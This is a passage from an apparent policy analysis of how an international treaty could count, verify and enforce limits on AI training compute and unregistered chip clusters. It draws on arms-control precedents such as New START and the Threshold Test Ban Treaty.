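New START's bomber rule drew the same criticism. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* pointed out that a country already at the previous treaty's lower bound of 1,700 warheads would have to remove only 150 to reach the new limit, and that the bomber rule might make even this unnecessary. If a state at the limit replaced ten single-warhead missiles with ten bombers carrying twenty cruise missiles each, it would gain 190 weapons while its official total stayed at 1,550.

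The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, accepted that New START arguably undercounted bomber weapons. But it said the United States could still track the number of Russian bombers by satellite and other intelligence, and it cited former diplomat Steven Pifer's point that START I had undercounted bomber weapons too.

Undercounting the weapons on bombers also encourages states to rely more on bombers, which negotiators may want. Bombers take hours to reach their targets and their crews can turn back, so they are less useful than missiles for a surprise attack. A state may therefore be safer if its rival's nuclear weapons are on bombers. New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers also restricted how far a state could exploit the undercount, and neither the United States nor Russia built a large new bomber fleet while the treaty lasted.

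The damage from an undercount therefore depends partly on how hard it is to switch to whatever is undercounted. Replacing missiles with bombers takes years and a great deal of money. AI developers might be able to move computation within weeks from a training stage that counts to one that doesn't, so a similar discount could be much more dangerous in a compute treaty.

### A clear limit without an agreed measurement

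Some treaties have set a numerical limit without an agreed way to count towards it. In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia promised to reduce their arsenals to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads, but they never agreed which warheads counted. The United States included only those on missiles and bombers ready for launch. Russia rejected this interpretation and did not provide a count of its own, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

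The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 shows the problem even more clearly. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons with a yield above 150 kilotons, the explosive power of 150,000 tons of TNT. Both agreed on what a kiloton was, but the tests were underground, so each side had to estimate the yield of the other's explosions from distant seismic recordings.

Seismologists first work out an explosion's magnitude, then convert it to a yield. The conversion depends on the rock. Beneath the American test site in Nevada, the upper mantle is hot and absorbs much of the seismic signal. The rock beneath the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is older and colder, and it transmits the signal better. Formulas that seismologists have commonly used for the two sites are

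Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. A 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who put this magnitude into the Nevada formula would get a yield of about 470 kilotons. A legal Soviet test could therefore look like a violation by a factor of three.

American analysts knew they had to correct for the difference but disagreed about the size of the correction. The two governments had planned to exchange geological data and the yields of some past tests, which would have helped settle the matter. But the exchange was to take place only on ratification, and the United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990.

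In January 1984, the Reagan administration reported to Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty, but admitted that the evidence was ambiguous. The Soviet Union denied this and accused the United States of exceeding the limit itself. In 1986, the CIA changed its method and lowered its estimates of Soviet yields. In 1988, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. In 1989, Soviet scientists published the yields of 96 earlier explosions at Semipalatinsk, which supported the larger correction. The conversion formula had probably made compliant tests look like violations.

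The two governments tried to settle the measurement dispute with the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. American scientists measured a Soviet explosion at Semipalatinsk, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. The American team favoured measuring yield with a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments record how quickly it shortens. Scientists can then calculate the yield from the shock wave's speed and the known properties of the rock. Both sides also recorded the explosions with seismometers, so they could compare the two methods and calibrate the seismic one.

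A new protocol in 1990 let each side use the cable method on the other's tests if their planned yield was above 50 kilotons, and place seismic equipment inside the other's territory. The two sides had taken sixteen years to agree on how to measure the limit. The treaty entered into force that December, seven weeks after the last Soviet nuclear test, when the limit hardly mattered anymore.

Even an agreed method leaves some error, which matters more when a reading automatically triggers a penalty. Because designers can't predict yields exactly, the parties to the 1974 treaty agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. This was sensible, but someone would have had to decide which breaches were slight and unintended.

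An automatic trigger for the 150-kiloton limit would need a numerical margin above it. American officials in the 1980s described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, and the cable method to within about 30%. Suppose that 95% of readings fall inside these ranges, with errors equally likely in either direction. If any seismic reading above 150 kilotons brought a penalty, a state that tested at exactly 150 would be penalized about half the time. Raising the trigger to 300 would reduce this to about one test in forty, but would detect a 250-kiloton test only about 30% of the time. With the cable method, a trigger at 195 would have the same rate of false penalties and detect the 250-kiloton test about 97% of the time. Because the trigger depends on the method even when the legal limit is the same, the drafters would have to specify the instrument, the conversion formula and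 the margin as well as the limit.

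## Training compute: how a limit would be counted and checked

Like the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, a limit on training compute needs an agreed method of measurement, a formula and a margin for error. Developers can calculate the size of a training run from either the model or the chips, and the two results can differ enough that the same run is under the limit by one method and over it by the other.

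### Two ways to calculate the size of a run

For most language models, the calculation from the model is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (nearly all of them weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model trains on. The computer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to predict the next token, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which cover counting under the EU's AI Act, give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training took about 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

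This formula assumes that a model uses all its parameters for every token, but many recent models use only some of them for each token. If a model has 600 billion parameters and uses 40 billion per token, a developer who enters the larger number will overstate the run's compute by a factor of 15.

The calculation from the hardware is

C = N × H × U × T

where N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of each chip, U is the utilisation (the share of that speed the chips achieve on average) and T is the time in seconds. For sixteen H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities, a utilisation of 50% gives

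16 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s

or about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP a year, which is where the earlier figures of about two weeks for 10^22 FLOP and four years for 10^24 come from. Scher and colleagues give times half as long because they assume 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers assumed here.

Inspectors can count chips, look up their peak speed and time the run, but utilisation is harder to establish. The Commission estimated that one model with a billion parameters took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, based on 370,000 H100-hours and an assumed utilisation of 50%. By the first formula, that much compute would mean training on about 110 trillion tokens, three times as many as in any of the Commission's other examples. The real utilisation was probably much lower, or the chips spent some of those hours on other work.

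A treaty could avoid arguments about utilisation by assuming a fixed value for it, much as START I counted each missile of a given type as carrying a set number of warheads. If every chip counted as running at full speed, inspectors would need only the number of chips and the hours they ran. But a run with 35% utilisation would count as nearly three times its real size.

The two formulas can give different totals even when the inputs are correct. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which can raise the work per parameter and token from six operations to eight. The Commission lets developers leave this recalculation out of the total. A run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP by the first formula could therefore involve 1.2 × 10^24 operations on the chips, and a treaty with a limit of 10^24 would have to specify which total counts.

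### What counts towards the total

The best existing examples of counting rules for training compute come from three domestic laws, none of which bans large training runs. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra safety duties. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the copy archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold, and its amended definition follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

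A counting rule has to cover several techniques besides the main training run. One is fine-tuning, a common form of post-training. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that worked. Developers can also train on synthetic data, which is text or other material that an AI produced. Distillation uses a large model's output to train a smaller one, and merging combines the weights of several models.

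| What to count | Scher and colleagues' draft | Commission's guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number precision | Actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher | Every operation counts equally | Integer and floating-point operations both count |
| Failed runs | Each run counts separately, even if the developer discards the model | Excluded if they help only through lessons that people learn | Not mentioned |
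| Fine-tuning | Separate run, with a lower limit | Added to the total, with a special rule for other companies | Added to the total |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts as training | Counts, but training a separate model to score the attempts doesn't | Added to the total |
| Synthetic data | Not mentioned in the definition of a training run | Producing it counts unless the data is public | Not mentioned |
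| Distillation | No special rule | Training the larger model doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Merged models | Not mentioned | Add up the training compute of all the models | Not mentioned |

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues limits the computation used in each training run, while the laws add up the computation behind each model. If a developer abandons a run after 2 × 10^24 FLOP and deletes the weights, it has still broken the agreement's limit. Under the EU's approach, there may be no model to count that computation toward. A limit on runs suits a treaty better, because inspectors can apply it without waiting to see what the developer does with the result.

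Number precision can also decide whether a run is legal. Suppose a developer performs 6 × 10^23 operations on 32-bit numbers. The Commission would count 6 × 10^23. If each 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones, as in the draft's formula for chip capacity, Scher and colleagues would count 1.2 × 10^24, which is above their threshold for a ban. California's mention of integers matters because a developer could otherwise argue that training with integer arithmetic involves no floating-point operations.

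Synthetic data can make an even bigger difference. Suppose a model writes 100 solutions to a problem and the developer trains it on the best ten. If each solution has n tokens, writing all 100 takes about 2P × 100n = 200Pn operations, and training on the best ten takes about 6P × 10n = 60Pn. The European Commission would count the discarded solutions too, for a total of 260Pn. A rule that counted only the updates to the model would count 60Pn, less than a quarter of that total.

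If one company modifies another's model, the Commission treats it as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could therefore add 9 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 3 × 10^25 without becoming responsible for it. Scher and colleagues' draft limits a single post-training run to 10^23 FLOP, a ninetieth as much. The Commission chose a proportion because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. But the company has to know the original total, which developers often keep secret, so a fixed number would be much easier to enforce automatically. If the company can't find out or estimate the total for a model in the high-risk class, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP.

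New York's original law also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. The 2026 amendment removed this clause, so a distilled model now has to reach 10^26 operations to count as a frontier model. A treaty without such a clause would let a developer use a large model from before the treaty to train a smaller one within the limit.

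The Commission accepts estimates that are, in the developer's best judgment, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer could honestly report 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a run of 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the EU's threshold. If a treaty banned runs above 10^24 FLOP and allowed the same tolerance, an estimate of 1.2 × 10^24 could come from a legal run of 8.4 × 10^23. Inspectors could be certain of a violation only when the estimate passed about 1.43 × 10^24, so an automatic penalty should start there rather than at the legal limit.

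### Checking a declared run

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a state must report any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts. The report must include the code, the data and an estimate of the total compute, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The inspectors could work out the planned total from the code, but reading it would show them some of the other country's most valuable commercial secrets. They would also need evidence that the chips ran the approved code and nothing else.

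*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, one way to show that no forbidden training run took place. The data centre logs what its chips did, inspectors check the log, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

For example, a data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in thirty days. At 50% utilisation, a training run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 560,000 chip-hours, or just under 8% of that total. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP and inspectors can account for 95% of the chip-hours, the remaining 5% is too little to reach the limit in one month but enough in two. If the limit is 10^27 FLOP, reaching it with the unexplained 5% would take about 130 years. A loose limit is therefore far easier to check at a known site than a strict one.

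A state could also hide computation by claiming that its declared work ran more slowly than it did. If it logs 25% utilisation for a run that achieved 50%, the run needed only half of the logged hours, and the state could use the rest for undeclared work. To detect this, inspectors would have to know how fast the declared work could have run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the problems researchers still have to solve.

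To check that the log is true, inspectors can repeat parts of the run. The developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, load the weights saved at the start of each, run the declared code and data, and compare the result with the next saved copy. If one interval in twenty is false, 60 checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one. However, the inspectors need a data centre that both governments trust not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A state might also design code or data to fool the partial check.

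Other methods measure the chips from outside. Inspectors could attach network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, and look for traffic that doesn't match the declared work. Power meters could help them estimate the chips' total computation. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone would reveal what the chips were doing if a state tried to disguise it.

Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about limiting the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together usually have to exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust its weights, while chips that run a chatbot only have to send text to its users. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections and a very slow link to the outside, which would make it inefficient to combine many groups for a large training run. This limit would probably need only minor changes to existing technology.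 It would make it harder to secretly train a model on chips declared for inference, but it wouldn't measure how much compute a declared run used.

Chips could also record their own activity. Baker and colleagues think this method could eventually have the smallest margin of error. Some of the necessary security features are already common, including secure boot, which checks a chip's software when the chip starts. But a state would have to trust a chip that its rival may have designed or tampered with, and owners might have to replace many existing chips.

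None of these technical methods is proven against a government determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect states could get around the chip features and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research and development. Inspectors can already visit sites, count chips and interview staff, and governments can set up whistleblower programmes. But somebody has to judge whether a witness is telling the truth, so testimony is better suited to starting an investigation than to triggering a penalty.

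Baker and colleagues also limited their study to uses of thousands of chips over several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months at 50% utilisation would perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the total that Scher and colleagues would ban. Methods that worked at this scale would suit the looser drafts but might miss violations of the strictest one.

### False declarations and undeclared runs

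A state can break a compute limit by lying about a run or by not declaring it. Suppose it reports 8 × 10^23 FLOP for a run that used 3 × 10^24. Because the run was declared, inspectors know where to look and can compare the report with the chips, logs and saved weights. The finding can be automatic if the treaty specifies the formula and the margin and makes a certified total conclusive.

If a run is undeclared, inspectors have no report to compare with the evidence. In a known data centre, they may find that the chips did more work than the log accounts for, but not learn what that work was. The treaty could make unexplained computation above a certain amount a violation in itself, so that inspectors wouldn't have to prove that anyone trained a model. This would make the finding more automatic, but a state could be punished for poor records or faulty meters. At a hidden site, inspectors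 would have to find the chips before they could measure anything.

An automatic penalty could also discourage governments from reporting violations by their own companies. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a state that discovers a run above the limit must report it and stop it. If the report automatically halted chip sales to that state, its government would have a strong reason not to report the run. The treaty could exempt runs that a government reports and stops within, say, ten days of the first operation above the limit. A deadline that began with the discovery would be harder to apply, because inspectors would have to establish when officials found out.

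### The weakening link between compute and capability

Even a perfectly measured compute total may be a poor indicator of how dangerous a model is. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. The Commission also calls training compute an imperfect proxy. Under its guidelines, a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP isn't a general-purpose model if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and someone has to judge whether that is the case.

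The compute needed to reach a given level of performance also falls over time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that it halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP could match a run of 10^25 FLOP from about 27 months earlier. The paper's range of five to fourteen months per halving puts that gap at about 17 to 47 months. The 43% margin for measurement error in the earlier example is equivalent to only about four months of progress at the eight-month rate.

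A newer model can also be more capable with less training compute. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model, because OpenAI relied more on post-training for GPT-5. OpenAI has not published either total. If the estimate is right, a limit set between the two totals would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. A ban at 10^24 would have stopped both, so this problem matters most for higher limits.

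Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it use more computation on each one. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, writes out long chains of reasoning, and its results on difficult mathematics problems improved when it used more computation per question. A limit on training doesn't count this computation, because the weights stay the same, but it does count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason this way. The limit therefore still covers part of the computation behind the improvement. Scher and Thiergart accepted that future agreements might have to cover inference or post-training as well as the initial training.

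These developments support the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker's criticism in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and that existing thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds only as a first filter. They argued that a regulator can use compute to choose which models to examine more closely, but should rely on other evidence to decide what the developer must do.

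The EU uses its threshold roughly in this way. A developer above 10^25 FLOP can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the same class because of its capabilities or impact. But more models pass the threshold as the industry grows. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

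Heim and Koessler's defence of training compute as a filter doesn't justify an automatic penalty. A developer whose harmless model is caught by a filter has to do some extra paperwork and testing, whereas a state penalised under a treaty for the same model could lose its supply of chips. Scher and colleagues instead defend a strict ban on the grounds that every model below the limit should be safe, even if many above it are safe too.

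A tenfold buffer against better algorithms would last a little over two years at the rate of progress Ho and colleagues estimated. An automatic compute limit would therefore stay relevant only if the parties kept lowering it or also enforced the draft's restrictions on research, which requires judgment.

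## Unregistered chip clusters: easy to define, hard to find

Inspectors can enforce a limit on chips without knowing what anyone trained on them. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires states to register every "covered chip cluster". An unregistered cluster is a violation even if its chips have never been used.

### What counts as a cluster

A covered chip cluster has more computing capacity than 16 H100s (a later version also limits the chips' total memory). Chips belong to the same cluster if any of these conditions holds:

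- they are in the same place
- the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total
- they work together over a network.

Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits per second because internet connections outside data centres are slower than that, so ordinary users are unlikely to create a cluster by accident.

To add up different kinds of chip, the draft uses total processing performance (TPP):

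TPP = 2 × M × b

Here M is how many trillion times a second the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, and b is the number of bits in each number. The 2 counts the multiplication and the addition in each step. An H100 performs 494.5 trillion steps a second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. Dividing another chip's TPP by 15,824 gives its value in H100-equivalents. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,800, or 1.31 H100-equivalents, so it takes thirteen of them to exceed the limit.

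The US government already uses this measure. In January 2026 it set a TPP of 21,000 as one of the limits for chips it would consider licensing for export to China, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Independent American laboratories have to confirm the declared TPP, as Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* explains. A treaty could use the same measure and testing, although China would presumably want some of the laboratories to be Chinese.

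Rounding can still decide a close case. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of 15,832, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, so sixteen of them total 253,312. The limit in Scher and colleagues' draft is 253,184. In If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, an earlier version of the same definition, it is 253,440 because the drafters rounded the H100's speed up. On speed alone, sixteen H200s therefore exceed the limit only in Scher and colleagues' draft. An annex giving every chip model a fixed value would settle such cases, much as START I did for missiles.

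The annex would also have to list which chips count. The draft defines AI chips as those designed primarily for AI, and adds that they may include other hardware that owners can effectively repurpose. The rule would then depend on purpose and capability, which it was meant to avoid. Scher and colleagues accept that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. A published list of chip models would create one, provided the inspectorate assessed new models before they went on sale.

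Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is clearly a covered cluster by itself, because it is a single rack-sized server with 72 chips, each faster than an H100.

If two rooms in one building each hold twelve H100s, the chips probably count as one cluster of 24 even if no cable joins them, because the draft's examples include three eight-chip servers in the same building. But the rooms may belong to different tenants, and neither would know that it had to register. If the rooms are in separate buildings with a slow link between them, whether they count as one cluster depends on whether the chips work together, which inspectors can't determine by counting them. A treaty could instead count all chips within a fixed distance of each other and make the landlord report them.

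A university can cross the line without anyone intending it. Forty-five of Nvidia's older A100s, bought by different departments over several years, equal about 14 H100s by speed, though the later memory limit would already cover them. If another department orders eight more, the total rises to nearly 17.

### Why sixteen

The drafters chose sixteen chips mainly because a cluster that small would need years to reach the amount of training the draft bans. Scher and colleagues think training on clusters below the limit poses minimal risk as long as the ban on research also holds. Very few individuals own that many chips, so the rule would mostly leave hobbyists alone. The drafters also didn't want a lower limit because small clusters are hard to find, although they say it may eventually have to fall to eight.

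The limit of sixteen H100s is low because the training ban starts at 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 64 H100s would reach that in about a year, so if the limit were 64, a state could break the ban on chips that nobody was monitoring. Sixteen can still look far too strict, since sixteen H100s would need about 2,000 years to match the largest known training runs in 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. But that is an objection to the training ban. Under the looser ban of 10^27 FLOP that Miotti and Aguirre propose, 64 H100s would need about 1,000 years, and a treaty could safely leave much larger clusters off the register.

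### A yes-or-no question once inspectors are inside

Under the draft, each state files its register within 120 days of the agreement taking effect and updates it at least every 90 days. The register gives the location, type and number of the chips in each cluster, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. States must also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, and wait for approval. An inspector who finds 3,000 chips in a warehouse can check whether they appear in the register or in an approved transfer.

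The owner is in violation even if the chips are broken or switched off. Broken chips count as working until the inspectorate certifies their destruction, just as empty missile silos still counted under START I. It also doesn't matter whether the owner meant to train a model, run a chatbot or sell the chips. All of this assumes the state lets the inspectors in.

The difficult cases are all near the limit, where a rounding error or a second tenant can change whether a site has to register. A treaty could keep the duty to register at 16 H100-equivalents but apply the automatic penalty only to unregistered sites above, say, 100. This would avoid most arguments about the definition, and a council could decide the smaller cases.

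### How size affects detection

Koopmanschap and Barten find that sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts, and satellite images show cooling equipment that is unusually large for such a small building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents the cooling looks much like a hospital's or a hotel's, and at 100 the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container.

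The table compares these prospects with the time each site would need to reach 10^24 FLOP at half its top speed. It also includes Scher and colleagues' timetable for registering clusters of each size.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target for registration | Detection without concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6 hours | Day 1 | Very likely |
| 10,000 | 2 days | Day 1 | Likely |
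| 1,000 | 23 days | Day 10 | Much less likely |
| 100 | 8 months | Day 100 | Difficult |
| 16 | 4 years | Year 2 | Very difficult |

A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents is a serious problem for the strictest draft, because satellites may well miss it and it could break the training ban in less than a month. The same site would need more than 60 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so a treaty with that limit could concentrate on large sites.

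Inspectors might miss even large sites that are deliberately concealed. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors couldn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. This matters for every draft because 100,000 H100s could reach 10^27 FLOP in about eight months.

The evidence for the 10,000 figure is thin. It comes from one test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, including a university cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that a single open study can't establish how small a site must be to escape all detection, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also describe their conclusions about concealment as very uncertain.

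The number of places to check grows quickly as the limit falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts. That is probably too low, but inspectors could still visit them all. The estimate for data centres above 0.1 megawatts, or about 100 H100-equivalents, is 10,000 to 30,000. At that size, inspectors would also have to consider other buildings, since millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts of electricity.

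For small sites, insiders may be a better source of information than satellites. Technicians know where they installed the chips, and distributors know who bought them. In 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30% of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A treaty could offer similar rewards and have inspectors follow up each tip.

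### The chips that nobody has placed

Inspectors can also start from the number of chips ever made and subtract those they have found. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

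Knowing who owns the chips doesn't tell an inspector which buildings house them. Epoch had identified sites housing only 15% of the chips, or about 3 million. A treaty inspectorate could find more, because Epoch looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. The inspectorate would also have declarations, sales records and the right to visit sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Even if inspectors located 99.9% of the world's chips, about 20,000 would still be missing, and that many H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day. The IAEA has the same difficulty accounting for plutonium at large plants. A gap in the accounts can give inspectors a reason to keep looking, but it can't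 serve as an automatic trigger, because it doesn't show who has the chips or whether they still exist.

### Tracking new chips and checking old ones

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, inspectors would monitor new chips from the manufacture of the processor and its memory through testing, packaging, sale and installation. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. If this worked, the stock of hidden chips could no longer grow, and it would lose value as the chips wore out or became obsolete, typically within a few years. The search would therefore be hardest in the treaty's first years.

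Chips that have already left the factory could report their own location. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, a reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is less than 100 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, since the network may be busy, and a chip that doesn't reply may be broken. Location checks are therefore better at confirming that a registered chip is where it should be than at proving a violation.

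The United States is moving toward requiring this technology. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether exported AI chips have reached countries such as China. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Congressman Bill Foster that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, though it was not yet law.

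The bill would not necessarily require chips to send a signal. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which also accepts periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who isn't a lawyer, rightly objects that owners can prepare for an audit if they know when it is coming. That version also gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

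Without waiting for the law, Nvidia announced on 30 November that cloud companies outside the United States specialising in AI chip rental would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates a chip's location partly from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that the software covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, and that Nvidia also planned physical checks but had not disclosed any penalties. Those chips make up about 0.5% of Epoch's worldwide total.

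Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) estimates that the software is accurate to about 20 miles at best, and notes that Nvidia had given no start date. That accuracy is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but a treaty register needs to record which building. China would also have to trust software that an American company wrote to support American audits. Scher and colleagues regard tracking through a chip's built-in software as a supplement that works better against individuals and companies than against governments.

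### When a private cluster is the state's violation

Companies own most clusters, so finding an unregistered one doesn't settle whether the state broke the treaty. Under the general law of state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a company's act usually isn't the state's. It becomes the state's act if, for example, the company was following the state's instructions or was under its control, or if the state later adopted the act as its own. A state can also be responsible for failing to prevent or stop a company's act if it had a duty to do so.

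The International Court of Justice drew this distinction in 1980, after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. It held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy, but did not treat the initial attack as Iran's act. It did treat the later occupation as Iran's act, because the country's leaders had endorsed it.

A treaty can replace these general rules with stricter ones. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies. An AI treaty could likewise make a state strictly liable for every unregistered cluster on its territory, whoever owns it. Inspectors would only have to establish the address and the number of chips, which suits an automatic trigger well. But a government could overlook 17 chips in an office far more easily than a rocket launch. As with forbidden training runs, a government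 that found a hidden cluster would also have a reason not to disclose it.

Scher and colleagues' draft leans towards strict liability, since each state "ensures" that all covered clusters on its territory or otherwise within its jurisdiction are in declared facilities. It gives states 120 days to find and consolidate these clusters, but the drafters' timetable allows about two years to find the smallest ones. An automatic penalty on day 121 could therefore apply to nearly every state with an AI industry, including those that had searched honestly.

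The draft is more lenient about clusters that people assemble later from loose chips. States must make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and detect these clusters. Lawyers call this a duty of due diligence, which means a state that tried hard enough has complied even if it failed. This is fairer, but enforcement would be discretionary because somebody has to decide how much effort was enough for a country with few inspectors, or for one whose police ignored a tip.

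The size of a site can be evidence of what the government knew. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines that damaged them in Albanian waters. The court refused to assume that Albania knew about the mines merely because of where they were, but it concluded from the evidence that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge. A government would similarly struggle to explain how it had missed a site using 10 megawatts. A court would still have to decide case by case whether the government knew, unless the treaty fixed a size above which the state is always responsible.

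A deadline for the government to act would keep most of the fairness of due diligence without requiring anyone to judge how hard the government tried. Once the inspectorate sent it the address of an unregistered private cluster, the government might have 48 hours to switch the chips off and 30 days to register or remove them. If it missed either deadline, the government itself would be in violation. Inspectors can record the date of the notice and whether the chips are off, registered or removed, so the penalty could be automatic.

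A government could abuse this rule by sponsoring a secret cluster through a company and giving it up when inspectors arrived. The treaty could limit the damage by denying the grace period to state-owned chips and to any site above 10,000 H100-equivalents. Proving that a government was behind a smaller private site would still take an investigation. Such a site could keep running until inspectors found it, and with 1,000 H100s it would exceed 10^24 FLOP in 23 days.

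## Missed declarations

When a government misses a declaration, the inspectorate already has the evidence, because the violation is that a report didn't reach its office by a certain date. Inspectors don't have to go out and find evidence, as they would if a company hid a chip cluster, so they don't need a satellite, a meter or permission to enter a building.

A government can fail to declare in four ways, and only the first two are this easy to establish.

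| Failure | Example | Evidence the inspectorate needs |
|---|---|---|
| Missing report | Nothing arrives for the first quarter | Its own log of receipts |
| Late report | A report due on 31 March arrives on 9 April | Its own log of receipts |
| Incomplete report | A list of 40 sites leaves out a 41st | Proof that the 41st site exists |
| False report | A site listed with 2,000 chips holds 3,000 | A count at the site |

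Drafters can make some incomplete reports count as missing by having the filing system reject any form with a blank box. A government that leaves out the serial numbers then hasn't filed. But software can't reject a form for omitting a site that isn't in its records.

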